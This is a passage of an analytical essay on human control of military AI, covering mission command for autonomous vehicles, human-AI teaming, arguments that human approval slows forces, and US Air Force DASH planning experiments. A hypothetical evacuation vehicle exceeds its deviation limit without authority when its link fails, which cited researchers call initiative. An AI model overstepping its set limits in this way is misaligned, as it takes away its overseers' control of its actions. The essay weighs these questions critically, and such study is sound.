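A more practical difficulty is where to put the thresholds. If every strike crosses one, SYNTHComm is human-in-the-loop control with better preparation. If very few do, the important human decisions are the constraints and weights, which somebody must choose before knowing what the enemy will do. In their table of autonomy levels, Annett and Giordano warn that at the top level human judgment is displaced from the point of action and responsibility becomes hard to attribute. Writing intent in early reduces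 the first problem they identify but makes this second one more likely.

### Giving the machine a mission

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and two other Australia-based researchers (2026) propose treating an autonomous machine as a subordinate under mission command. In this approach, which armies already use, a commander explains an operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The researchers prefer "command" to "control" because they define control as requiring a person with direct oversight and the ability to intervene, and both depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

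In their fictional example, an unconscious soldier needs surgery, but air defenses keep helicopters away, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle presents three routes: one fast and exposed, one slower and partly covered, and one slowest and best hidden. The commander chooses the second and ranks concealment above speed. If a deviation will add more than 5 percent to the travel time (three minutes on a one-hour trip), the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

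The researchers follow the mission under this shifting rule. The middle column below shows the same events under a stricter rule that requires approval for any change to the plan.

| Event | Every change needs approval | The vehicle acts within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot | It requests permission to slow down and waits | It slows down, adding 2–3 percent to the trip, and reports this |
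| A fallen tree blocks the track | It stops and requests a detour | It finds a detour that adds 7 percent and, being over the limit, sends a recommendation |
| The message fails to get through | It stays where it is | It takes the detour and sends a notice |
| The link returns | The commander approves and the detour begins | The commander approves a detour already under way |

If the trip was meant to take an hour and the link is down for ten minutes, the soldier reaches surgery about four minutes late under the shifting rule and at least 14 minutes late under the fixed one. That is a real advantage, although an exception for lost links could improve the fixed rule.

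The third row matters most because nobody gave the vehicle authority to exceed the limit. The order did not cover a lost link, and the vehicle inferred from the commander's intent that it should go on. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate shows. For an ambulance it probably is, because waiting is more dangerous than a detour. A weapon, by contrast, would have to break off or consult an operator under Directive 3000.09. The right response to lost contact therefore depends on which mistake would be worse, and people have to decide that before the mission.

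The example also has the problem of late approval, because the commander chooses among three routes that the vehicle generated, using the vehicle's own estimates of time and risk. This is still better than a yes-or-no choice, since the commander can vary the assumptions and see how the estimates change.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise a 2020 assessment of how far mission command can apply to machines. That assessment gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. They change all four to "yes," with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Mutual trust remains a "no" because a commander can have confidence in a vehicle, but the vehicle cannot trust the commander. The story is weak evidence for the revision, since a fictional vehicle cannot show what real ones can do. The researchers acknowledge that the capability is fictional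 and that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's understanding of a mission.

### Judging the whole system by its fit

The two designs above give little guidance on how a commander would know when to trust the machine with more authority. Pfaff (2026) addresses this question in *From Reliability to Fit*, published in the Autumn 2026 issue of *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. He proposes asking whether the people, software, data and procedures together fit the environment in which they operate, rather than whether the AI is reliable by itself.

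Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether a vehicle is a tank is a puzzle, and testing can show how often software gets it right. What an enemy commander intends is a mystery. A good plan may fail and a bad one succeed, so the outcome does not show whether the advice was sound. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects machines to take over much of the work of assembling the picture, leaving people to interpret it, judge the risks and decide how to act. People would then spend more of their time on mysteries.

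Fit has three parts. Suppose an enemy brigade moves bridging equipment toward a river. Representational fit is whether the system detects the movement and displays it clearly without overloading anyone. Inferential fit is whether the staff and software together produce plausible explanations, such as a planned crossing or a feint. Adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the system revises them if the brigade does not cross. Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the system's assessment was diverging from events.

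Pfaff also warns, drawing on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Users stay alert when a system often fails, but they stop checking once failures become very rare. This is a problem for any rule that hands over authority as confidence rises, because the handover would come just when people had stopped looking for mistakes.

Fit is a better way to think about command than a single accuracy score. But Pfaff offers no scale or threshold for it, so it is less useful to an officer who must decide within a minute whether to hand over air defense. He compares good-enough performance to that of a predator, which doesn't have to catch all of its prey. However, a force that misjudges a target may kill the wrong people, which is a more serious failure than going hungry for a day.

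### Would Western forces team better?

If both sides can obtain similar AI, any advantage has to come from how they use it. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, argue that this favors the United States and Britain. RUSI produced the report jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that promotes US technological competitiveness. In their view, both countries trust their forces to adapt and innovate at the lowest level, have long experience of combining different arms, and are free of the "authoritarian pathologies" of endemic corruption, promotion for loyalty and heavy censorship. Rivals would find these strengths hard to copy even with identical technology.

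Software that takes over staff work, such as planning and logistics, would plausibly let a small unit with few staff officers do more by itself, including when it has lost contact with headquarters. A force that already lets junior officers act on their own should gain more from this than one that doesn't.

The claim has not been tested, however. It rests on three workshops between November 2022 and February 2023, a literature review and consultations with experts. Kaushal and colleagues also attach serious caveats. They expect no lasting Western lead in AI, and they describe a rival model in which China's People's Liberation Army uses AI to give senior commanders tighter control over tactical units. They say it "remains to be seen" which model is more promising. They also point out that algorithmic trading gave individual traders more control but made the market more complex and uncertain.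 Many units acting on their own initiative could have the same effect on a campaign. Western armies are also less uniform than the claim suggests. Hepworth and colleagues quote research that found considerable differences in how these armies practice mission command.

### A simulated team loses its trust

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) uses a computer simulation, with no human participants or operational data, to examine what happens inside a team as authority shifts. In the simulated scenario, a cyberattack would shut down an air-defense network in a coastal city for an hour and might also cut hospital data links. One operator and one AI system spend an hour assessing proportionality, the legal test that weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage.

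The model tracks six quantities: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, shared awareness of the situation, the operator's trust in the AI, the AI's authority, and the operator's mental workload. Authority starts low, at 0.20, and changes according to this rule:

rate of change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The first term is therefore 0.18 and the other two cancel out, so authority begins to rise.

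For about half an hour, the simulated operator and AI learn from each other, trust becomes better calibrated, and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce the AI's autonomy, and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The score is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, so the team must delay, abort or replan the attack.

Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective because it reproduces behavior that doctrine would predict. That conclusion is generous, because the model partly derives military advantage from the AI's authority, so taking authority away lowers the score by assumption. The scenario also requires authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but the rule does not guarantee this. With trust and shared awareness at their starting values, authority would keep rising even if uncertainty reached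 1.0. As printed, the workload equation subtracts the share of work still done by hand, so the operator's burden falls faster when the AI does less. This looks like an error. The 44 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how a real team would perform. The simulation is more useful for identifying the danger that a team may extend authority to the AI gradually and then withdraw it all at once in the middle of a task.

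### Is the software a teammate?

The dispute is partly about what counts as a team. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers reporting experiments on human-AI teams and found five main types. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI advised one person who made the final decision, which is close to ordinary human-in-the-loop approval. In the next largest, with 11 studies, at least three members with different roles shared leadership. In one of these studies, software navigated while two people flew the aircraft and took reconnaissance photographs. Seventeen of the 53 papers used commercial games such as *Overcooked* and *Rocket League*.

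Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer from one kind of team to another. Their data present an even bigger problem for advocates of shifting authority, because leadership rotated among the members in only three of the studies: a card game, a problem-solving exercise and a simulated aircraft emergency. Most experiments on "human-AI teams" therefore tested other arrangements. The Air Force's planning experiments also need to be checked to see which arrangement they tested.

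The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling software a teammate. According to the National Academies report, he thinks the term will mislead and disappoint users, and he prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear that people are in control. The report's committee replied that armed forces have long worked with animals, so not every member of a military team has to be human. In its view, membership depends on function and does not imply equal authority or responsibility.

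The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a search dog can be part of a team although its handler answers for what it does. But people do read motives into machines. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a programming quirk, leading soldiers to conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant. That error matters little until the soldiers rely on the vehicle's supposed loyalty. RUSI's *Trust in AI* offers a safer standard, which is to expect certain behavior from the AI without attributing intentions or morality to it.

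No advocate of these designs proposes to hold software responsible. Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always somebody to hold accountable, because a machine's deployment results from a chain of human decisions. Annett and Giordano are less confident, because spreading authority across designers, commanders and operators makes responsibility harder to trace. Both views can be right, since somebody may be responsible in principle even when investigators cannot establish who. A log helps investigators only if it records who held authority at each moment.

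The remaining objection is that people may not know, during the action, whose decision it is. As the second Patriot friendly-fire loss showed, a change of state can have effects that the person in charge does not expect. Clear orders could help, but they would have to specify who may transfer authority, what event transfers it and what happens if the link fails. The order in the evacuation example omitted the last of these. Each rule also makes the arrangement less flexible, and rules cannot give the person more time. Under all of these designs, a decision is most likely to return to a human when the situation is uncertain or the stakes are high, which is also when that person needs the most time to understand the situation.

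## The case that people will slow the force down

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that a high-intensity war will not leave people enough time to make the decisions reserved for them. They reject "humans with AI," the idea that AI will help people make important decisions but will not make them itself. Human-in-the-loop control and most human-AI teaming fit that description. Hill and Gerras expect both to fail under this time pressure, which would leave machines to make some lethal decisions without anyone's approval.

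### Why adding a person can make things worse

Hill and Gerras reduce the case for "humans with AI" to four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines will never have.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people will never have.
3. Together, people and machines have more abilities than either has alone.
4. People and machines working together will therefore outperform either working alone.

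They mainly dispute the last step, because an extra ability is useful only if there is time to use it. Suppose software takes one second to identify an incoming drone and is right 95% of the time. An officer who checked its answers would catch most mistakes, but each check takes 30 seconds. If the drones arrive in 20 seconds, adding the officer makes the defense worse, however good the officer's judgment is.

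They doubt the first step too. In the opening essay of the series, Gerras and Hill (2024) examine expert intuition, such as that of firefighters who size up a blaze by matching it to earlier ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that such intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular, the expert has practiced in it many times, and feedback is prompt and clear. War rarely meets any of these conditions. The psychologist Paul Meehl found that even crude statistical formulas predicted patients' outcomes at least as accurately as clinicians did. Gerras and Hill conclude that armed forces should test the superiority of human judgment instead of assuming it.

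### How people clear a backlog

The title of the second essay refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They fall behind and hide the chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras expect a similar decline in military headquarters. First, more sensors, large numbers of autonomous systems and complex networks force people to make harder decisions faster. Then a backlog forms, because decision-makers cannot slow the battle, and each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date. Finally, people improvise, because everyone else is likely to be too overloaded to help and giving up goes against military culture.

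One improvisation is to approve recommendations in bundles. An officer who accepts a list of 40 strikes as one decision knows little about each of them. Hill and Gerras regard such an officer as on the loop, even if the force still claims to have a human in the loop. Another improvisation is to defer to the machine by skipping the usual checks, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, a system for selecting targets in Gaza.

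The third is to change the system's settings without permission:

| Setting | How changing it helps the operator | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Urgent decisions become routine ones | Actions elsewhere fall out of sequence |
| Response time | Deadlines move back | Actions elsewhere fall out of sequence |
| Information shown | Summaries replace details | The operator misses a crucial fact |
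| Level of automation | The software handles more by itself | It makes decisions it is not equipped to make |

These shortcuts are dangerous partly because the steps of a fast kill chain depend closely on one another. Hill and Gerras draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small errors in complex, tightly connected systems can quickly grow into large accidents. If one officer takes another minute to identify aircraft, a missile crew later in the chain may lose the minute it needed to fire.

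This account of how people behave is plausible, and the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" fits it. But Hill and Gerras do not measure how often officers take such shortcuts or how much harm results. They cite an experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. A similar effect in targeting would be a serious argument against approving a machine's recommendations, but choosing whom to hire is very different from choosing whom to attack.

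### When the attacker sets the pace

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues more narrowly that people should keep making the decisions in planning, intelligence, logistics and most other defense work, except in contests where the attacker's speed determines the outcome. The clearest of these are in cyber defense. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by cybersecurity researchers, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028.

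AI tools can now write a fix as well as find the flaw, but a person still has to review the fix. If attackers need only minutes, they may get in during the review. The figures don't show how much of a defender's delay comes from review, since testing a fix and installing it on thousands of machines also take time. Still, the case for skipping review is fairly strong for software fixes, because a defender can often undo a bad one. The contributor wants rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, and is much more cautious about lethal force.

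Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, used two attack scenarios in negotiations with the AI company Anthropic over its terms of service, according to Pirate Wires. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while everyone is asleep, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. In the other, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drone scenario.

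In both examples, people can't direct every shot, but they might still be able to authorize the defense. With 90 seconds, an officer might be able to release all the interceptors with one order, and the base commander could set the laser to automatic before going to bed. Armed forces have worked this way for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, as systems that can choose and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. So machines already have to make some engagement decisions. The dispute is over how far to extend this from defense to attack, especially where civilians live.

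The Cipher Brief contributor's best point is that approval that has become a formality delays the force and catches few errors, giving it "the worst of both options." In an example that doesn't involve AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes. The escorts often did not understand the code they were approving. The contributor would either slow or narrow the work until people can properly review it, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls and accountability to match. Neither course is a general argument for autonomy, and the contributor concedes that most of the autonomous systems now entering service lack the test evidence to justify trusting them.

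### Judgment in the design

If people cannot judge well during the fight, they could do more of their judging beforehand. In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Santoro (2026) argues that last-minute human overrides work worst for life-and-death decisions. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van and must rely on weak cues, such as how a van moves and where it stops. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress.

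Any rule for stopping vans will sometimes miss a threat and sometimes attack innocent people. Suppose 100 white vans pass in a week and two carry explosives. A strict threshold might stop one of the two and hit no innocent vans, while a looser one might stop both but also hit five innocent vans. An officer can't work out which threshold is right by studying a particular van more closely, because the choice is about how many innocent deaths to risk to stop a bomb. Santoro wants commanders and political leaders to set the threshold in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it doesn't depend on how nervous each soldier is.

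Santoro is right that the choice is a matter of policy, but applying the policy to an unfamiliar case is harder. He replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a stressed soldier will do no better. However, the soldier may recognize that something is strange and hold fire, which a model that fails without warning will not do. Santoro's criticism of overrides is also weaker when the operator has a separate source of information, such as a patrol near the van.

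Santoro would still have operators watch the system's overall performance and step in when its pattern of engagements starts to drift. That is easier than judging every target, but drift takes time to show. If designers accept one wrong strike in 50 and conditions change so that one in 10 is wrong, 20 strikes will produce two wrong ones on average instead of 0.4. The operator has to learn about those two before suspecting a problem, and by then people may have died. This monitoring works better for a system that makes many small, reversible decisions than for one that launches strikes.

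Moving judgment into the design also spreads responsibility among more people. Santoro thinks military law can handle this because it already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and the same distinctions could apply to engineers and procurement officers. The former defense official Michael Horowitz told ChinaTalk that American and international law in effect require human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system.

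### What Petraeus and Flanagan leave to commanders

David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan predict in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." They sound as if they would remove people altogether. They expect formations of autonomous air, ground and sea systems, some as large as a battalion, to coordinate at machine speed and keep fighting when jamming cuts them off. They call this "autonomy from launch." Unlike a cruise missile, which follows a set path, these systems would adapt to changing conditions within a commander's limits.

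The rest of the essay gives people many duties. Before a mission, commanders specify what success looks like, which targets and actions the machines may choose, where and for how long they may operate, and when they must abort. They also decide how the machines should respond to unforeseen conditions. During the mission, they monitor progress and can redirect or recall the machines while communications last. Petraeus and Flanagan also leave it to people to decide when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves political aims, and they hold commanders accountable throughout.

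Petraeus and Flanagan would still keep some human approvals. In their example, a commander lets machines attack enemy armor moving in a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. That requirement would rarely apply in open country but could apply to most strikes in a city. A circle with a 500-meter radius covers almost 0.8 square kilometers, so if a city had one school or hospital in every square kilometer, evenly spaced, the rule would cover about 79 percent of it. Their position is therefore less extreme than their prediction, because it takes people out of the loop for strikes on armor in the corridor whenever the link is down but keeps them in the loop near schools and hospitals.

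Their evidence about the present is also mixed. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv in reportedly the first offensive operation to use only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders, with drones overhead. The attack succeeded, and the brigade lost no machines to jamming. But people controlled the machines, watching shared video and coordinating by hand. Petraeus and Flanagan present the attack as a step toward autonomy, but it also shows that a force with human operators can win against a capable enemy if it plans its communications well. They estimate that drones with AI-assisted targeting number only in the thousands, among millions of remotely controlled ones.

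Escalation is a particular problem for their division of labor. They warn that opposing autonomous systems could respond to each other and, within minutes, produce an exchange no commander intended. In that case, reserving escalation for people would achieve little unless the preset limits also stopped the machines from answering every attack with a larger one.

Preset limits also go out of date. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, according to Petraeus and Flanagan, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, so at least 30 updates could arrive during one revision. A commander who controls machines through preset limits needs somebody to check after each update that the machines still stay within them. In March 2026, Petraeus and Flanagan complained that no major US command was responsible for developing joint doctrine for autonomous formations. In May they warned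 that the $54.6 billion the Pentagon had requested for autonomous warfare could be wasted without such doctrine, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). The Pentagon has since created an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Petraeus welcomed in October but still wanted much faster change, according to *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* (Livingstone, 2026).

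### Other ways to clear the backlog

A backlog of decisions does not by itself mean that the machine should decide, because a force can also train more reviewers. Hill and Gerras answer that a person can't find assistance "when everyone needs help." That is true of an officer looking for help mid-battle, but less true of a force that has already staffed its headquarters for the worst day.

The force can also set priorities. A commander could sensibly change several of the settings that Hill and Gerras worry about. Much of the danger comes from making such changes secretly and in haste. It is reckless for a desperate operator to secretly give routine decisions lower priority, but the same change can be good planning if the commander has tested it and told everyone who depends on it.

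Hill and Gerras would probably reply that even a well-organized force will run out of people, because an enemy with cheap drones can always send more. They could add that short human pauses add up when hundreds of machines depend on one another. Both replies are reasonable for a drone swarm but weaker for a strike on a bridge or a headquarters, which will still be there in ten minutes.

Preset limits avoid the pauses, and the people who set them still exercise control, like the commander who releases a swarm over a valley for an hour. Hill and Gerras might say this is what they have been asking for, but they want what they call empowered military AI to make lethal decisions under great uncertainty, and limits work best where uncertainty is low. Petraeus and Flanagan delegate the attack on armor in a corridor but leave the harder case, near a school, to a person. Their essay therefore supports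 only part of Hill and Gerras's case.

### A tired officer and an untested machine

An exhausted reviewer's failures also don't show that the machine would do better alone. To find out, a force would need to give the same attack to the machine alone, the machine with a rushed reviewer, and the machine with enough reviewers. Even a rushed reviewer may notice an absurd target. The Cipher Brief contributor calls such catches "genuinely valuable," although they are becoming rarer as AI improves.

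Meehl's findings support the use of machines in war less than they seem to. His formulas worked in a field where researchers could find out what had happened to the patients. Kahneman's requirement of clear feedback applies to software too, and in war a force may never learn whether the people in a van were fighters. Gerras and Hill point out that a machine can survive its mistakes more easily than a soldier and learn from them, but it can learn only if somebody discovers the mistakes.

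In their third essay, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras sensibly propose that military AI should have to beat the best human experts in simulations of complex and uncertain battles. Under this demanding standard, the military could not field a machine merely because the people it replaces are tired. But they also urge planners to assume that AI will surpass human decision-making in war. They would accept the opposite conclusion only after failures that would probably last decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a reasonable way to run a research program, but it gives a commander no reason to trust a particular weapon today.

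Their other argument for urgency is that rivals will not wait. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, reasons to fear disloyalty in their own armies, and reasons to fear an American lead. These pressures could push them toward autonomous weapons, but that isn't evidence that such weapons would win. Petraeus and Flanagan note that China's military has published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting its data and disrupting its algorithms. Chinese planners evidently see dependence on AI as a weakness they can exploit, and China's own machines could have the same weakness.

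Hill and Gerras also quote Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would still have let people supervise the AI. His remark is a forecast, and Hill and Gerras cite no battle or exercise in which a force lost because it waited for approval. Two of their War College colleagues, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from repeated wargames. In the podcast episode *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, they and Spahr accept that AI is good at processing data and speeding up staff work, but they worry that machines will rush commanders into decisions that are efficient in the battle but disastrous for the war.

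## What planning experiments and wargames have measured

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing AI planning tools with its battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. It calls each test a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams get two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one kind of decision, and battle managers try it in simulated combat. The decisions come from the Transformational Model, an Air Force framework that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

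Most published results on human-AI teaming compare people against software. A few describe people using the software, but none gives an error rate for the decisions they made with it.

### DASH 1: seven times faster

The April 2025 sprint dealt with a decision called "perceive actionable entity," in which a battle manager works out which actions toward something on the battlefield are possible, permitted and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and one military team wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

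Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes how battle managers worked through a scenario without the new tools, then faced similar scenarios with them. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the series, said that the human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error."

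The sevenfold speedup was measured for crews using the software, but the error rate covers only the software's own answers. Cannon gave no error rate for the aided crews, so it is unclear whether they caught the software's mistakes, missed them or added their own. The crews had also already practiced by the time they got the software, which favored it. Giving half the crews the software first would have removed that advantage, although practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster in two weeks.

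### DASH 2: "on par" but not always viable

The task in July 2025 was to "match effectors," or choose the best available weapon system for a known target. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a complicated case might need one weapon on each of two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. The scenario also included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools.

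Officials have given different speed figures for this sprint. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the series, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many solutions. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, said the software produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference per plan. The difference in total time is 120-fold. An airman told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. Ohlund did not explain his lower figure, which may be an average across the seven tools or may include the time people spent using them.

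The accounts of accuracy seem to conflict too. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance." General Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a human would have to stay in the loop to check them for the foreseeable future. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The headline is a little unfair, since the software in that example overlooked a relevant fact rather than inventing one.

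The software could have been on par with the crews and still produced many plans that would have failed, if the crews also made many mistakes. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. The crews would have been on par with that software if they were also right about 70% of the time.

Even at the same error rate, a reviewer also has more errors to find when the software produces more plans than people do. At 70% validity, three human plans contain about one bad plan and ten machine plans contain three. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those would be bad. Nobody can read 300 options during a battle, so the software ranks them. The useful figure would be how often its first few choices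 are sound, but none of the official accounts includes it.

Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors also take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, wanted to begin with narrow uses of AI where operators still have a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. But the tools in DASH 2 seemed most helpful where that intuition was weakest. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of reconnaissance aircraft when he needs a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said that he lacked the training to fully use the other services' systems. A battle manager in that position benefits greatly from the software's suggestions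 but would struggle to check them.

### DASH 3: the best tool against typical human plans

In September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce complete courses of action, including alternative routes, timing, refueling and support from other aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the operators typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Software tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

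The 97% is the score of the best of the seven tools, while the 48% describes human planners in general. Picking the best tool after the test inflates its score. If each tool produced valid plans 85% of the time in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93% on average by luck alone. The gap in DASH 3 is probably too wide for luck to explain, but the fair comparison would be the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. Better still, the Air Force could retest the winning tool on new problems.

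Ohlund gave several more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave people tasks outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapon performance. People under pressure forgot or misremembered them, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, "does not forget."

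The company with the best tool did a lot of human work before the test to standardize the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form its software could use. The planning time of less than a minute excludes this work, and people would have to repeat parts of it in a war as weapons ran out or the commander's guidance changed.

The setting was artificial in two other ways. First, the experiment used unclassified approximations of real weapons data so that companies could take part without months of security approval. This made the task less familiar for the people, who normally work with real data, and it leaves open how the software would perform on classified networks. Second, the simulation included little weather, which staff introduced by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but because weather was so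 limited, the 97% is poor evidence that the tools no longer made the kind of mistake General Claude described.

With well-prepared data, the best AI tool planned unfamiliar operations much faster than these operators and made far fewer errors. The figures do not show how it would compare with an experienced staff planning a familiar airstrike. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

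### MASH and the July 2026 sprint

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of those steps in an experiment called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third built a course of action around the match. The tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel also took part.

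Errors accumulate when the steps are linked. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time, and their errors were independent, about 91% of the final plans would be error-free. Across all 13 steps, the share would fall to 67% unless a person or another program caught some of the mistakes.

MASH has produced little data so far. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The one published comparison comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and could complete five or six with the tool. His comparison is one officer's impression, and the team had gained a week's practice in between.

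Still, Sochia was describing people using the software, as Cannon was when he reported the sevenfold gain in DASH 1. Both gains are far smaller than the 16-fold to 400-fold speedups that officials reported for the software's output in DASH 2. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a crew using a very fast tool gets only part of the tool's speed.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a member of the Space Force. Teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the official U.S. Air Force account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Researchers again measured runs with and without the companies' software, but the account gives no times or validity rates, and none appear to have been published by early December. The Air Force released the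 account on September 8, judging by Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026).

The July scenarios changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and that the series was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios." DASH 2 had a simulated enemy, but none of the accounts from 2025 or 2026 describes an opposing team that studied the crews' plans, jammed their links or fed false data to their software. So far, the experiments have measured planning speed and quality without an adapting opponent, which would be needed to support a claim of overmatch.

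### Would the software do better alone?

The table shows what the Air Force has published for each way of working.

| Experiment | People alone | Software's output | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run, no times given | Errors "on par" with people's | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in 16 minutes | Ten plans in eight seconds, accuracy "on par" | Tested, no figures given |
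| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool | No figures given |
| MASH, May 2026 | 50–60 minutes per task (one captain) | No figures given | Five or six tasks in that time (same captain) |
| DASH, July 2026 | Tested, no figures given | No figures given | Tested, no figures given |

The last column has no measure of quality. Even if the Air Force published its comparisons of aided and unaided crews, they would show only that people do better with software than without it. The case for human-AI teaming, and for using human approval to catch errors, also requires the person to improve on what the software would do alone.

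Whether human review improves the software's plans depends heavily on how good the software is. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches two-thirds of the bad plans but also rejects one good plan in ten. The reviewer replaces each rejected plan with their own, which is valid 48% of the time, like the human plans in DASH 3. If the software is right 70% of the time, this reviewer raises the share of valid plans to 76%, but if it is right 97% of the time, the reviewer lowers the share to 93%.

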